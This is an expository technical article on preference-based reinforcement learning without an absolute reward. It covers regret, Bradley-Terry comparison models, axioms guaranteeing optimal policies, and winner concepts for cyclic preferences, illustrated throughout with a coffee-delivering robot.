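# Optimality and regret in preference-based reinforcement learning without an absolute reward

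## What does a learner know when it sees only comparisons?

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and tries to collect as much of it as possible. In the preference-based version, a person instead compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one, and the agent learns from many such choices. Engineers have trained robots, game-playing programs and large language models this way. For language models, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The lack of a numerical reward is a problem for the theory, because the standard definitions of the best behaviour and of how far a learner falls short of it both refer to the reward.

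Preference-based reinforcement learning arose because rewards are hard to specify. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four problems. An agent may collect reward without doing the job, like a robot vacuum cleaner that hides dirt from its camera. A reward often has to guide the agent as well as define the goal, and the two purposes are hard to balance. Some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in a cancer treatment problem, call for an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. Combining several objectives into one reward requires knowing how to trade them off, which nobody may know. The methods in the survey, many of them from 2010 onwards, combine preference learning, which fits predictive models to pairwise comparisons, with the reward-free decision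 processes that Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2004. The most closely related approach is inverse reinforcement learning, where an expert demonstrates the task and the algorithm looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations. In preference-based learning, the agent produces the behaviour and the expert only judges it, so the expert's own skill at the task does not limit the agent's performance.

### The decision process with its reward in place

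An episodic decision process has a set of states, a set of actions and a fixed number of steps, $H$. At step $h$ the agent observes the state $s_h$ and chooses an action $a_h$. The state and action together determine the distribution of the next state. After $H$ steps the episode ends and another begins. The record of one episode is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. It may be random, and it may depend on the whole episode so far.

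Now attach a reward to each step and write $r(\tau)$ for the total over the trajectory. The value of a policy is its expected total reward,

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[\,r(\tau)\,],$$

and an optimal policy $\pi^\star$ is one with the highest value. When there are finitely many states and actions such a policy always exists. Regret is the value that a learner gives up while it is still learning. If it plays policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret after $K$ episodes is

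$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\pi_k} \right).$$

Suppose a robot carries coffee from a kitchen to an office, with $H = 2$. At the first step it chooses between a corridor, which is clear with probability 0.8 and blocked with probability 0.2, and a courtyard. At the second step it hands over the coffee, which is hot if the corridor was clear (total reward 2), cold if the corridor was blocked (total reward 0), and lukewarm if the robot took the courtyard (total reward 1). The corridor policy has value 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and the courtyard policy has value 1, so the corridor policy is optimal. A robot that takes the courtyard on its first ten mornings and the corridor every morning after that has a regret of 10 × 0.6 = 6. A blocked corridor on the eleventh morning adds no regret, because regret depends on the values of the chosen policies, not on the reward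 received on a particular morning.

Small regret also means that the learner has found a good policy. If regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, the average shortfall per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, and a policy picked at random from the $K$ that the learner played has that shortfall in expectation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, determined the best possible regret rate for a process with $S$ states and $A$ actions when the agent observes every reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, the rate is $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ once $K$ is at least $SAH$, so it takes about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest.

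### What goes when the reward goes

Without the reward, the problem still has states, actions and probabilities of moving between states. Trajectories and policies are also unchanged. The robot still has two routes, and the corridor is still blocked one time in five. But value was an average of rewards, so it is no longer defined. Neither are the optimal policy, the ε-optimal policy and regret, which are all defined in terms of value.

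Even a complete and correct ranking of trajectories does not settle which route the robot should take. Suppose the robot learns, with certainty, that hot coffee is better than lukewarm and lukewarm better than cold. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit that ranking and favour the corridor. Rewards of 1.1, 1 and 0 fit it equally well, but the corridor is then worth only 0.88 and the courtyard is the better route. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) makes the general point that the usual criterion for comparing policies is an expectation, which purely ordinal information about trajectories does not supply.

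### A model of the rater

To get further, theorists assume something about how raters arrive at their answers. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, define a comparison oracle, a mathematical stand-in for the human rater. It takes two trajectories and returns one bit, which is random, with

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big).$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r$ is a reward that the learner never observes, and $\sigma$ is the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. This probability rises with the difference. The probabilities of the two possible answers must sum to one, so $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) = 1$, and therefore $\sigma(0) = ½$. Wang and colleagues also require that the algorithm actually generated both trajectories, because people may be unable to judge artificial ones, such as random pixels.

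The commonest choice of link is the logistic function, which gives the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,(r(\tau) - r(\tau'))}}.$$

The scale $\eta$ controls how reliably raters pick the trajectory with more reward. At $\eta = 0$ they pick either trajectory with equal probability, and as $\eta$ grows they approach always picking the one with more reward. Many papers set $\eta = 1$, so that reliability depends only on the size of the reward differences. With $\eta = 1$, hot coffee (reward 2) beats lukewarm (reward 1) with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and beats cold (reward 0) with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. With $\eta = 5$, hot beats lukewarm with probability $1/(1+e^{-5}) \approx 0.99$.

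The rater's inconsistency helps the learner work out how far apart two rewards are. If hot coffee beats lukewarm in 73% of a long run of comparisons, and the learner knows that the link is logistic with $\eta = 1$, then the difference in reward must be about 1. The learner could not have worked this out from the noiseless ranking of the three coffees. The method works badly for large differences, though, because the logistic curve flattens out. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, measure the flatness by a constant κ, the reciprocal of the curve's slope at the largest possible gap. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, κ is above 22,000. An option that is 9 units ahead loses about one comparison in 8,100, and an option that is 10 units ahead loses about one in 22,000, so asking a few hundred people would not be enough to tell the two gaps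 apart.

There is one thing that no number of comparisons can reveal. Add a constant $c$ to the reward of every trajectory, and

$$\big(r(\tau) + c\big) - \big(r(\tau') + c\big) = r(\tau) - r(\tau'),$$

so every preference probability stays exactly as it was. Coffees worth 102, 101 and 100 produce the same answers as coffees worth 2, 1 and 0. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) states the same fact for rewards that depend on the whole trajectory in any way at all: the feedback depends on the reward only through differences. This particular ignorance does no harm. Every policy's value moves up by $c$, the best policy is still the best, and regret, being a difference of values, does not change. Wang and colleagues simply measure every trajectory against one fixed trajectory, whose reward they may as well call zero. Other changes to the reward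 can also leave the comparisons alone, and some of those matter more.

### Trajectories, distributions and policies

A preference can compare two trajectories, such as one that ends with hot coffee and one that ends with lukewarm coffee. It can also compare two probability distributions over trajectories, such as an 80% chance of hot coffee and a 20% chance of cold coffee against a certainty of lukewarm coffee. Or it can compare two policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Raters usually judge trajectories, but optimality is a property of policies, and much of the theory concerns how judgments about trajectories relate to the optimality of policies.

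In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) judge a policy by the distribution over trajectories that it induces in its environment, and they state the goal of learning as a preference relation on such distributions. Some distributions are not induced by any policy. For example, no policy of the coffee robot produces hot coffee for certain. Different policies can also induce the same distribution, as when they differ only in states the robot never enters.

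Getting from trajectories to distributions takes an extra assumption. Two people who both rank hot above lukewarm above cold can disagree about whether the corridor is worth the gamble, and no verdict on a single pair of cups will show it. A common way across is to average. The win probability of $\pi$ against $\pi'$ is the chance that a trajectory from the one is preferred to a trajectory from the other,

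$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi,\; \tau' \sim \pi'}\big[P(\tau \succ \tau')\big].$$

For the corridor against the courtyard, with $\eta = 1$, this gives 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 ≈ 0.639. Applying the link function to the difference in value, 0.6, gives 0.646 instead. The figures are close, but they are different quantities. The Bradley-Terry model describes verdicts on trajectories, and replacing the rewards with values does not extend it to policies.

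Some methods ask raters to compare two states, or two actions in the same state, which is more convenient for the algorithm than comparing whole trajectories. But Wirth and colleagues point out that a rater must foresee an action's long-term consequences to judge it usefully, whereas anyone can say which of two finished attempts went better. The algorithm then has to work out which of the many actions in a trajectory led to the verdict. Trajectory comparisons were the most common form of feedback in their survey and remained so in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). When episodes are long, raters often see short segments instead, and most work assumes that they judge a segment by the reward summed over it. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a method for learning from segments without fitting a reward, questions this assumption because a person may well prefer a segment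 for where it ends.

### A hidden reward, or none

Almost every definition and theorem in preference-based reinforcement learning depends on whether a reward exists but is hidden from the learner, or does not exist at all.

In the hidden-reward case, a reward function determines the comparison probabilities through a link function, but the learner never observes the reward. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) describes a typical protocol. In each round, the learner runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one bit indicating which of the two resulting trajectories the rater prefers. Value, optimal policy and regret keep their ordinary meanings. The learner cannot compute its own regret, but one can still prove bounds on it. The hidden reward need not be a sum over steps. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee,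 2021) lets it depend on the trajectory as a whole, so it can represent the preferences of a customer who dislikes getting the same thing twice. A good policy may then have to depend on earlier actions.

General preferences are described only by a table of probabilities, $P(\tau \succ \tau')$ for each pair of trajectories. The only requirement is that $P(\tau \succ \tau')$ and $P(\tau' \succ \tau)$ sum to one. There may be no reward that fits the table, even when each judge ranks the options consistently. For example, three colleagues might rank three deliveries as $x, y, z$, as $y, z, x$ and as $z, x, y$. If a colleague chosen at random judges each comparison, $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$, and $z$ beats $x$, each with probability ⅔. A hidden reward would have to satisfy $r(x) > r(y) > r(z) > r(x)$ under any increasing link function that equals ½ at zero, which is impossible. Without a reward,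 "the policy with the highest value" is undefined. Wang and colleagues therefore aim for a von Neumann winner, a policy, usually randomised, that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Colaço Carr and colleagues call the assumption that raters have an underlying reward unrealistic and hard to verify. It probably is hard to verify, but the Bradley-Terry model does make testable predictions. Under it, the odds of one trajectory beating another are $e^{\eta(r(\tau) - r(\tau'))}$, so odds multiply along a chain. With $\eta = 1$, the odds of hot over lukewarm are about 2.7 to 1, and those of lukewarm over cold are the same, so the odds of hot over cold should be about 7.4 to 1. Frequencies that persistently break this rule refute the logistic link, though a different link might still fit. A persistent cycle refutes every such link. Passing these tests on a few pairs is weak evidence about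 the enormous number of pairs that nobody has compared.

### The one-step case, and two ways of counting

With only one state and one step, a trajectory is a single action, and the problem becomes a dueling bandit. In each round, the learner picks two options, called arms, from a set and sees only which one wins. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims consider search engines, where a user's behaviour shows fairly reliably which of two rankings is better but gives no score for either. The journal version of *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* adds two other examples of things with no natural scale, the taste of food and the attractiveness of products.

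Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume a hidden reward for each arm and the Bradley-Terry link. In *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) start from a matrix of win probabilities alone. They warn that the best arm and the regret are much less obvious in this setting than with numerical rewards, because the matrix may contain cycles and each round involves two arms instead of one.

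In principle, the general problem can also be treated as a dueling bandit in which each arm is a whole policy, but the number of arms is a problem. A process with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps has $2^{50}$, or about a million billion, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and step. An algorithm that treats these policies as unrelated needs new comparisons for each pair it ranks. Practical algorithms make use of the states and actions that trajectories share, so comparing one pair also gives information about others.

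Multi-step problems also require a distinction that ordinary reinforcement learning does not need, between sample complexity and query complexity. Sample complexity is the number of interactions with the environment that a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, and query complexity is the number of comparisons it needs from raters. In the protocol of Pavlovic and colleagues, $K$ rounds take $2KH$ steps in the environment and $K$ comparisons, so 1,000 rounds with 100 steps per episode take 200,000 steps and 1,000 comparisons. The ratio need not be fixed. The learner of Wang and colleagues consults the rater only when the reward functions that still fit the earlier answers disagree about a new trajectory, and it can keep exploring in between without using the rater's time. In the bandit literature, "sample complexity" usually means the number of comparisons, which is called query complexity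 here. Both measures count every comparison equally, however bad the two options were. Regret increases when the options are worse, so it requires a unit for measuring how bad they were.

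## When does an optimal policy exist without a reward function?

Colaço Carr and colleagues define the goal of learning as a ranking of distributions over trajectories. Their framework, the Direct Preference Process, uses only this ranking, without numerical scores. It assumes the ranking is fixed and noiseless, and does not address how a learner might recover it from fallible raters.

A Direct Preference Process has a finite set of observations, a finite set of actions, a horizon $H$, an environment, and a relation $\succeq$ on distributions over trajectories. Writing $A \succeq B$ means $A$ is at least as good as $B$, $A \succ B$ means $A$ is strictly better, and $A \sim B$ means the two are equally good. The agent may see only part of the state, and its next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far, as a user's next message to a chatbot depends on the whole conversation.

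Write $g$ for a history, the record of an episode up to some step, and $D^{\pi}(g)$ for the distribution over complete trajectories when the episode has begun with $g$ and $\pi$ chooses every action from there on. A history is attainable if some policy reaches it with positive probability. A policy $\pi^\star$ is optimal if

$$D^{\pi^\star}(g) \succeq D^{\pi}(g) \quad \text{for every attainable history } g \text{ and every policy } \pi.$$

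An optimal policy has to be best from the start of the episode and from every situation that could arise later, including situations it would never reach itself. Some policy always meets this requirement when there is a reward function, but it can be impossible to meet without one.

### The axioms and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The relation is a preorder if every distribution is at least as good as itself and if $A \succeq C$ whenever $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$ (transitivity). It is total if it ranks every pair, possibly as a tie. The other axioms are about mixtures, where $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)C$ draws a trajectory from $A$ with probability $\alpha$ and from $C$ otherwise.

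- **Consistency:** if $A \succeq B$, then $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)C \succeq \alpha B + (1-\alpha)C$, for every $C$ and every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Convexity:** the same implication holds in both directions, so $A \succeq B$ if and only if $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)C \succeq \alpha B + (1-\alpha)C$.
- **Interpolation:** if $A \succeq B \succeq C$, then some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 inclusive gives $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)C \sim B$.

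Economists usually call convexity "independence" and interpolation "continuity". Much of this section depends on the difference between consistency and convexity. Under consistency, mixing in a third distribution can never reverse a preference, but it can turn a strict preference into a tie. Convexity also rules out such ties.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that these axioms pin down expected utility. In the notation used here, $\succeq$ is a total convex preorder with interpolation if and only if there is a reward function $r$ on histories such that

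$$A \succeq B \iff \mathbb{E}_A\Big[\sum_{h} r(g_h)\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_B\Big[\sum_{h} r(g_h)\Big],$$

where $g_h$ is the history up to step $h$. The total reward of each trajectory is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant.

The proof constructs the numbers, and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a short version. The best trajectory gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Any trajectory in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its value is the probability of the best in that gamble. For the coffee robot, hot coffee gets 1 and cold coffee gets 0. If lukewarm coffee is as good as a 50% chance of hot, it gets 0.5, and the corridor, with its 80% chance of hot, is the better route. If lukewarm is as good as a 91% chance of hot, the courtyard is better. These are the two sets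 of rewards that a plain ranking of the three coffees could not distinguish.

In the hidden-reward case, judging policies by their expected hidden reward satisfies every axiom, and an optimal policy exists. When no reward function explains the preferences, at least one axiom must fail, and whether an optimal policy still exists depends on which one.

### A complete and transitive ranking with no optimal policy

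A total preorder on distributions over trajectories is not enough to guarantee that an optimal policy exists, as Colaço Carr and colleagues show in their Proposition 14. In their example, the agent acts twice and chooses $a^0$ or $a^1$ each time. Every episode starts with the observation $o^0$, and after each action a fair coin decides whether the agent sees $o^0$ or $o^1$. Let $g$ be the history in which the agent has played $a^0$ and then seen $o^0$. Each distribution's score is the expected number of times that $a^1$ occurs if every trajectory in the distribution begins with $g$, and minus that number otherwise. Distributions with higher scores are preferred, so the ordering is total and transitive.

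At the start of the episode, no policy can guarantee reaching $g$, because the coin may come up $o^1$. Playing $a^1$ less is therefore better, and the best policy never plays it. That policy scores 0, whereas one that saves $a^1$ for $g$ scores −½. But once the agent is at $g$, every possible trajectory begins with $g$, so playing $a^1$ scores 1 and playing $a^0$ scores 0. A policy that is best from the start must play $a^0$ at $g$, which it reaches half the time, so it cannot also be best from $g$.

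The axiom that fails is consistency. Take a trajectory $\tau_1$ that begins with $g$ and continues with $a^1$, and a trajectory $\tau_2$ that begins with $g$ and continues with $a^0$. By the scores, $\tau_1$ beats $\tau_2$ by 1 to 0. Now mix each of them, half and half, with a trajectory $\tau_3$ in which the agent plays $a^0$, sees $o^1$ and plays $a^0$ again. Neither mixture lies wholly inside $g$, so the scores become −½ and 0, and the preference has reversed. (The paper's own choice of $\tau_3$ starts from $o^1$, which never happens in this environment. The one used here can happen, and that matters because the theorem below only needs consistency among attainable trajectories.)

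The example is contrived, but an ordinary goal fails in the same way. When people block the corridor, the coffee robot can either wait, which means cold coffee, or push through, which has a 90% chance of delivering hot coffee and a 10% chance of scalding somebody. The goal is to maximise the expected quality of the coffee (hot 2, lukewarm 1, cold or spilt 0) while keeping the probability of a scalding to at most 5%. Distributions that exceed this cap rank below all those that meet it, and among them, a higher probability of scalding ranks lower.

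At the start, a policy of pushing through whenever necessary carries a risk of 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, well under the cap, and has the highest available expected quality, 1.96. Once the robot is facing the crowd, the risk of pushing is 10%, which exceeds the cap. The best policy from there is to push with probability one half, which differs from the best policy at the start, so again no policy is optimal from every attainable history.

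Reinforcement learning problems often include constraints of this kind, and are then called constrained Markov decision processes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that objectives with such constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

### Why consistency is enough

Theorem 15 of Colaço Carr and colleagues is the positive result. Suppose that $\succeq$, restricted to distributions over attainable trajectories, is a total consistent preorder. Then a deterministic optimal policy exists. There is also a recursive test for optimality. Write $D^{\pi}(g, a)$ for the distribution when the agent plays $a$ at $g$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. If

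$$D^{\pi}(g) \succeq D^{\pi}(g, a) \quad \text{for every attainable unfinished history } g \text{ and every action } a,$$

then $\pi$ is optimal. In words, no single change of action, at any point, leads to something better.

The proof needs one lemma. If $B_i \succeq A_i$ for each $i$, then a mixture of the $B_i$ is at least as good as the mixture of the $A_i$ with the same weights. To prove this, we replace the $A_i$ by the $B_i$ one at a time. Each replacement changes only one component, so by consistency the new mixture is at least as good as the previous one. By transitivity, the final mixture is at least as good as the original.

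The rest of the proof is by backward induction. At the end of an episode no choices remain, so every policy is optimal from there. Now take a history $g$ one step earlier, and assume that $\pi$ is optimal from every history that can follow $g$. Since there are finitely many actions and the ordering is total, some action $a^\star$ gives a distribution $D^{\pi}(g, a^\star)$ at least as good as the others, and we define $\pi$ to play it at $g$. Any other policy $\pi'$ starting from $g$ produces a mixture, over its choice of action and the next observation, of the distributions it achieves afterwards. By the induction assumption and the lemma, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ after that observation cannot make the mixture worse. The result is a mixture of the distributions $D^{\pi}(g, a)$, which by the lemma is no better than $D^{\pi}(g, a^\star)$, so $\pi$ is optimal from $g$. The same argument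 applies at each earlier step, back to the first.

This argument uses neither numbers nor interpolation. Consistency lets the agent settle each later history separately, which the 5% cap prevented. It also means that the agent never gains by randomising its own actions, though someone could accept the first use of consistency and object to the second. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the usual rationality axioms only to lotteries that nature draws before the agent carries out its plan, not to the agent's own randomness. Entropy-regularised policies, which deliberately keep some randomness in their choice of action, can then be rational, and a deterministic optimum is no longer guaranteed.

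Under consistency alone, playing only top-ranked actions at each attainable history is sufficient for optimality, but not necessary. For example, suppose that the agent acts once, that one action wins and the other loses, and that the ordering puts every distribution with some chance of winning in a top tier and everything else in a bottom tier. This ordering is total and consistent. A policy that tosses a coin between the two actions is in the top tier, so it is optimal even though it plays the losing action half the time. Colaço Carr and colleagues claim that playing only top-ranked actions is both sufficient and necessary, which is true if convexity is added.

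### Two orderings with an optimum but no reward

Because Theorem 15 asks for less than the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, some goals have an optimal policy although no reward function reproduces their ordering.

The first is a tie-breaking rule. It compares two distributions by the expectation of one quantity, and uses a second quantity only if they tie on the first. Suppose the robot first compares the probability that nobody gets scalded, and then the expected quality of the coffee. Guaranteed hot coffee is then better than guaranteed lukewarm coffee, which is better than a guaranteed scalding. Interpolation requires some gamble between hot coffee and a scalding to be exactly as good as lukewarm coffee. No such gamble exists, because any risk of scalding, even one in a billion, makes the gamble worse than lukewarm coffee, and with no risk it is better. The rule satisfies convexity, so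 interpolation is the only axiom that fails.

Backward induction works here. When the robot faces the crowd, waiting carries no risk and pushing carries a 10% risk, so it waits. At the start, both routes are free of risk if the robot waits when blocked, but the corridor has an expected quality of 1.6 and the courtyard has a quality of 1. The optimal policy is to take the corridor and wait if people block it.

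The second ordering treats some event as an unacceptable risk. If a distribution $A$ gives the event probability zero, its score is the expectation of an ordinary utility $u$. If $A$ gives it a positive probability $p$, its score is $\beta e^{p}$, where $\beta$ lies below every value of $u$. The paper omits the condition that $\beta$ must also be negative, without which more risk could raise the score. With $\beta = -1$ and the coffee values 2, 1 and 0, certain hot coffee scores 2 and certain lukewarm coffee scores 1. If each instead carries a 1% chance of a scalding, both score $-e^{0.01} \approx -1.01$. This turns the strict preference into a tie, which violates convexity, but does not reverse it, so consistency holds. Interpolation also fails, because every gamble with some risk of a scalding scores below −1 and therefore cannot match lukewarm coffee.

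The two rules differ when danger is unavoidable. If every route carries the same 1% risk, the tie-breaking rule still favors the route with the hottest coffee, while the unacceptable-risk rule, applied at the start, ranks all the routes equal. A robot following the second rule must still deliver the hottest cup it can once the danger has passed, because its policy must also be optimal from those later histories.

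Goals like the first have a well-developed theory. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity the remaining axioms still give an expected utility, but the utility is a vector whose entries are compared in order of priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this to sequential decisions. Their Safety First axiom makes a lottery with any chance of one particular outcome, however small, worse than every safe lottery. Together with continuity among the safe outcomes, this axiom reduces the vector to two entries, one for the probability of safety and one for ordinary utility. With finitely many states and suitable discounting, they prove that some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. Citing Colaço Carr and colleagues, they conclude that the basic properties of optimal policies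 do not depend on continuity.

Here, "no reward function" means that no reward reproduces the whole preference ordering. A reward that produces the same optimal policy still always exists. Once the deterministic optimal policy is known, we can assign a reward of 1 to each action that agrees with it and −1 to each that does not. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use this construction for policies that depend only on the current state, and it works equally well for policies with memory. It can't help find the optimal policy, because it requires knowing that policy already, and it ranks all other policies by how often they agree with the optimal one, which has little to do with how good they are.

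In a known environment, a less artificial reward may also work. If the robot loses $c$ units of coffee quality for a scalding, pushing through the crowd is worth 1.8 − 0.1$c$ and waiting is worth 0, so any penalty above 18 gives the right behaviour. If pushing scalds one person in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed 1,998. In practice, the result means that no finite penalty works for every crowd. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simpler scalar reward may suffice when the environment is fixed, and that goals which permit no trade-offs may be uncommon. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives further examples of objectives that no function from trajectories to real numbers can express. Each of them must break one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

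### Bellman's equations, and rewards that forget the past

The standard way to compute an optimal policy in reinforcement learning is to solve Bellman's equations, named after Richard Bellman, who published them in the 1950s. They follow from the recursive test. Suppose a reward $r$ does express the ordering. Then $D^{\pi}(g) \succeq D^{\pi}(g,a)$ says that the expected total reward of following $\pi$ from $g$ is at least that of playing $a$ first. The rewards earned before $g$ are the same on both sides and cancel. Write $V^{\pi}(g)$ for the expected reward from $g$ onwards. Since $V^{\pi}(g)$ is an average over the actions that $\pi$ might play, it can only be at least as large as every term if it equals the largest, and so

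$$V^{\pi}(g) = \max_{a} \Big( r(g) + \sum_{o} P(o \mid g, a)\, V^{\pi}(g, a, o) \Big).$$

The reward in this equation may depend on the entire history. Most algorithms assume a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, and this takes another axiom. Bowling and colleagues call theirs temporal γ-indifference. Let $t$ be a single step of experience, and let $t \cdot A$ be the distribution in which $t$ comes first and a draw from $A$ follows. In terms of utility, the axiom states that

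$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big),$$

so putting the same step in front of two futures shrinks the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ and does nothing else. The factor lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a discount. They prove that a Markov reward with such a discount expresses a preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and this one.

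Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier used two other axioms. Memorylessness requires that a shared past never affect the comparison of two futures. It gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that comes later. Additivity, a stronger axiom, fixes the multiplier at 1, so the rewards are simply summed. The customer who dislikes getting the same dish twice violates memorylessness, because the better dish today depends on what was served yesterday.

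Several goals that are each Markov can combine into one that is not. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proves an impossibility result for agents that serve several people who discount the future differently. Suppose one person discounts each step by 0.9 and another by 0.5, and the agent initially weights them equally. Five steps later, the weights in the original plan are 0.59 and 0.03. An agent that goes back to equal weights at that point will abandon its plan. To stick to it, the agent has to track how the weights have changed, which the paper makes possible by adding one parameter per objective to the state.

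None of this rules out an optimal policy in a Direct Preference Process, because policies there can depend on the full history, but it does matter for an agent with limited memory. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that, for goals with convexity, such an agent can behave optimally if and only if there is an action that is optimal after every history in each group of attainable, equally long histories it cannot tell apart. For example, if the only optimal action is to go left after one history in a group and to go right after another, no policy available to the agent is optimal.

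### How demanding are the assumptions?

The finite horizon is probably the easiest assumption to accept, since raters can only watch finished recordings. Without it, backward induction has no final step to start from. For endless interaction, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, it produces an equally good or better distribution over histories of that length. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out, this allows the preferred policy to alternate for a long time, provided the comparison eventually settles. But it may never settle. If one policy earns 1 at the first step and 2 at every odd step after that, and another earns 2 at every even step, the first is ahead after every odd step and the second after every even step. Neither then counts as at least as good as the other, even though the ordering of finite histories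 is complete.

Completeness is harder to defend. It allows ties but requires a judgment about every pair. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider incomparable, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the economist Robert Aumann's objection that completeness is a demanding requirement for whoever holds the preferences. Theorem 15 relies on completeness whenever the agent picks a top-ranked action. If two actions are incomparable, there may be no top-ranked action, and the most one can ask for is a policy that no other policy beats.

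Calling incomparable options tied doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one delivery is better than another exactly when it is at least as good on both speed and care, and better on at least one. Then a delivery that scores (2, 2) is better than one that scores (1, 1), and one that scores (0, 3) is incomparable with both. If we call (0, 3) tied with each, transitivity makes (1, 1) as good as (2, 2), even though (2, 2) is better.

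The assumption furthest from practice is that somebody can supply an ordering of distributions. Raters compare finished trajectories. They hardly ever say whether they would prefer an 80% chance of one outcome to the certainty of another, yet the axioms are almost entirely about such judgements. People can make these judgements, as an example in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) shows. Its reward function ranks success first, then a gamble between success and a crash, then idling, then a crash. A designer who would rather the agent idled than gambled can see at once that the reward is wrong.

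The number of such judgements is the larger obstacle. A process with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps has 3.2 million trajectories, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms alone allow a separate value for each. Additivity cuts this to one number for each of the 200 possible transitions between states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also prove that, under additivity, preferences among lotteries from a single starting state determine the preferences from every state reachable from it, so nobody has to judge episodes that begin halfway through. But additivity amounts to assuming a Markov reward, which the Direct Preference Process was meant to avoid.

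Without a reward function, the usual approach is to rank one policy above another if its probability of beating the other exceeds one half. Weng notes that this ranking can contain cycles. When it does, it is not transitive, so Theorem 15 does not apply.

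## Which policy is best when preferences are probabilistic or cyclic?

When preferences among policies form a cycle, like those among the three deliveries earlier, whichever policy the learner chooses, raters prefer another one. Weng describes three responses. The first papers on dueling bandits assumed that cycles never occur. Later work borrowed scoring rules from voting theory, and the most recent approach lets the learner choose among policies at random.

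These responses lead to four definitions of the best policy, all of which use only the win probabilities $P(\pi_i \succ \pi_j)$ between policies in a finite list, $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$. The list can contain every deterministic policy, because a process with finitely many states, actions and steps has finitely many such policies. A policy compared with itself wins with probability ½.

### Four definitions of a winner

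A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician and voting theorist, is a policy $\pi_i$ that beats every other policy:

$$P(\pi_i \succ \pi_j) > \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every } j \neq i.$$

A Copeland winner is a policy that beats the largest number of others, so it maximises

$$C(i) = \#\{\, j : P(\pi_i \succ \pi_j) > \tfrac12 \,\}.$$

A Borda winner, named after Condorcet's rival the Chevalier de Borda, has the highest average win probability against the others:

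$$B(i) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P(\pi_i \succ \pi_j).$$

A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution $w$ over the list such that

$$\sum_{i} w_i\, P(\pi_i \succ \pi_j) \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The learner draws a policy from $w$ at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. This procedure is itself a randomised policy, and no policy beats it more than half the time.

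| Winner | Always exists? | Can be random? | Agrees with the Condorcet winner, if there is one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | No | No | Yes, by definition |
| Copeland | Yes, perhaps with ties | No | Yes |
| Borda | Yes, perhaps with ties | No | Not always |
| von Neumann | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a policy A is the Condorcet winner, it is also the only Copeland winner, because it beats all $K-1$ other policies and each of those loses to A. Always playing A is also the only von Neumann winner, because any mixture $w$ that sometimes plays another policy wins less than half the time against A and so fails the definition.

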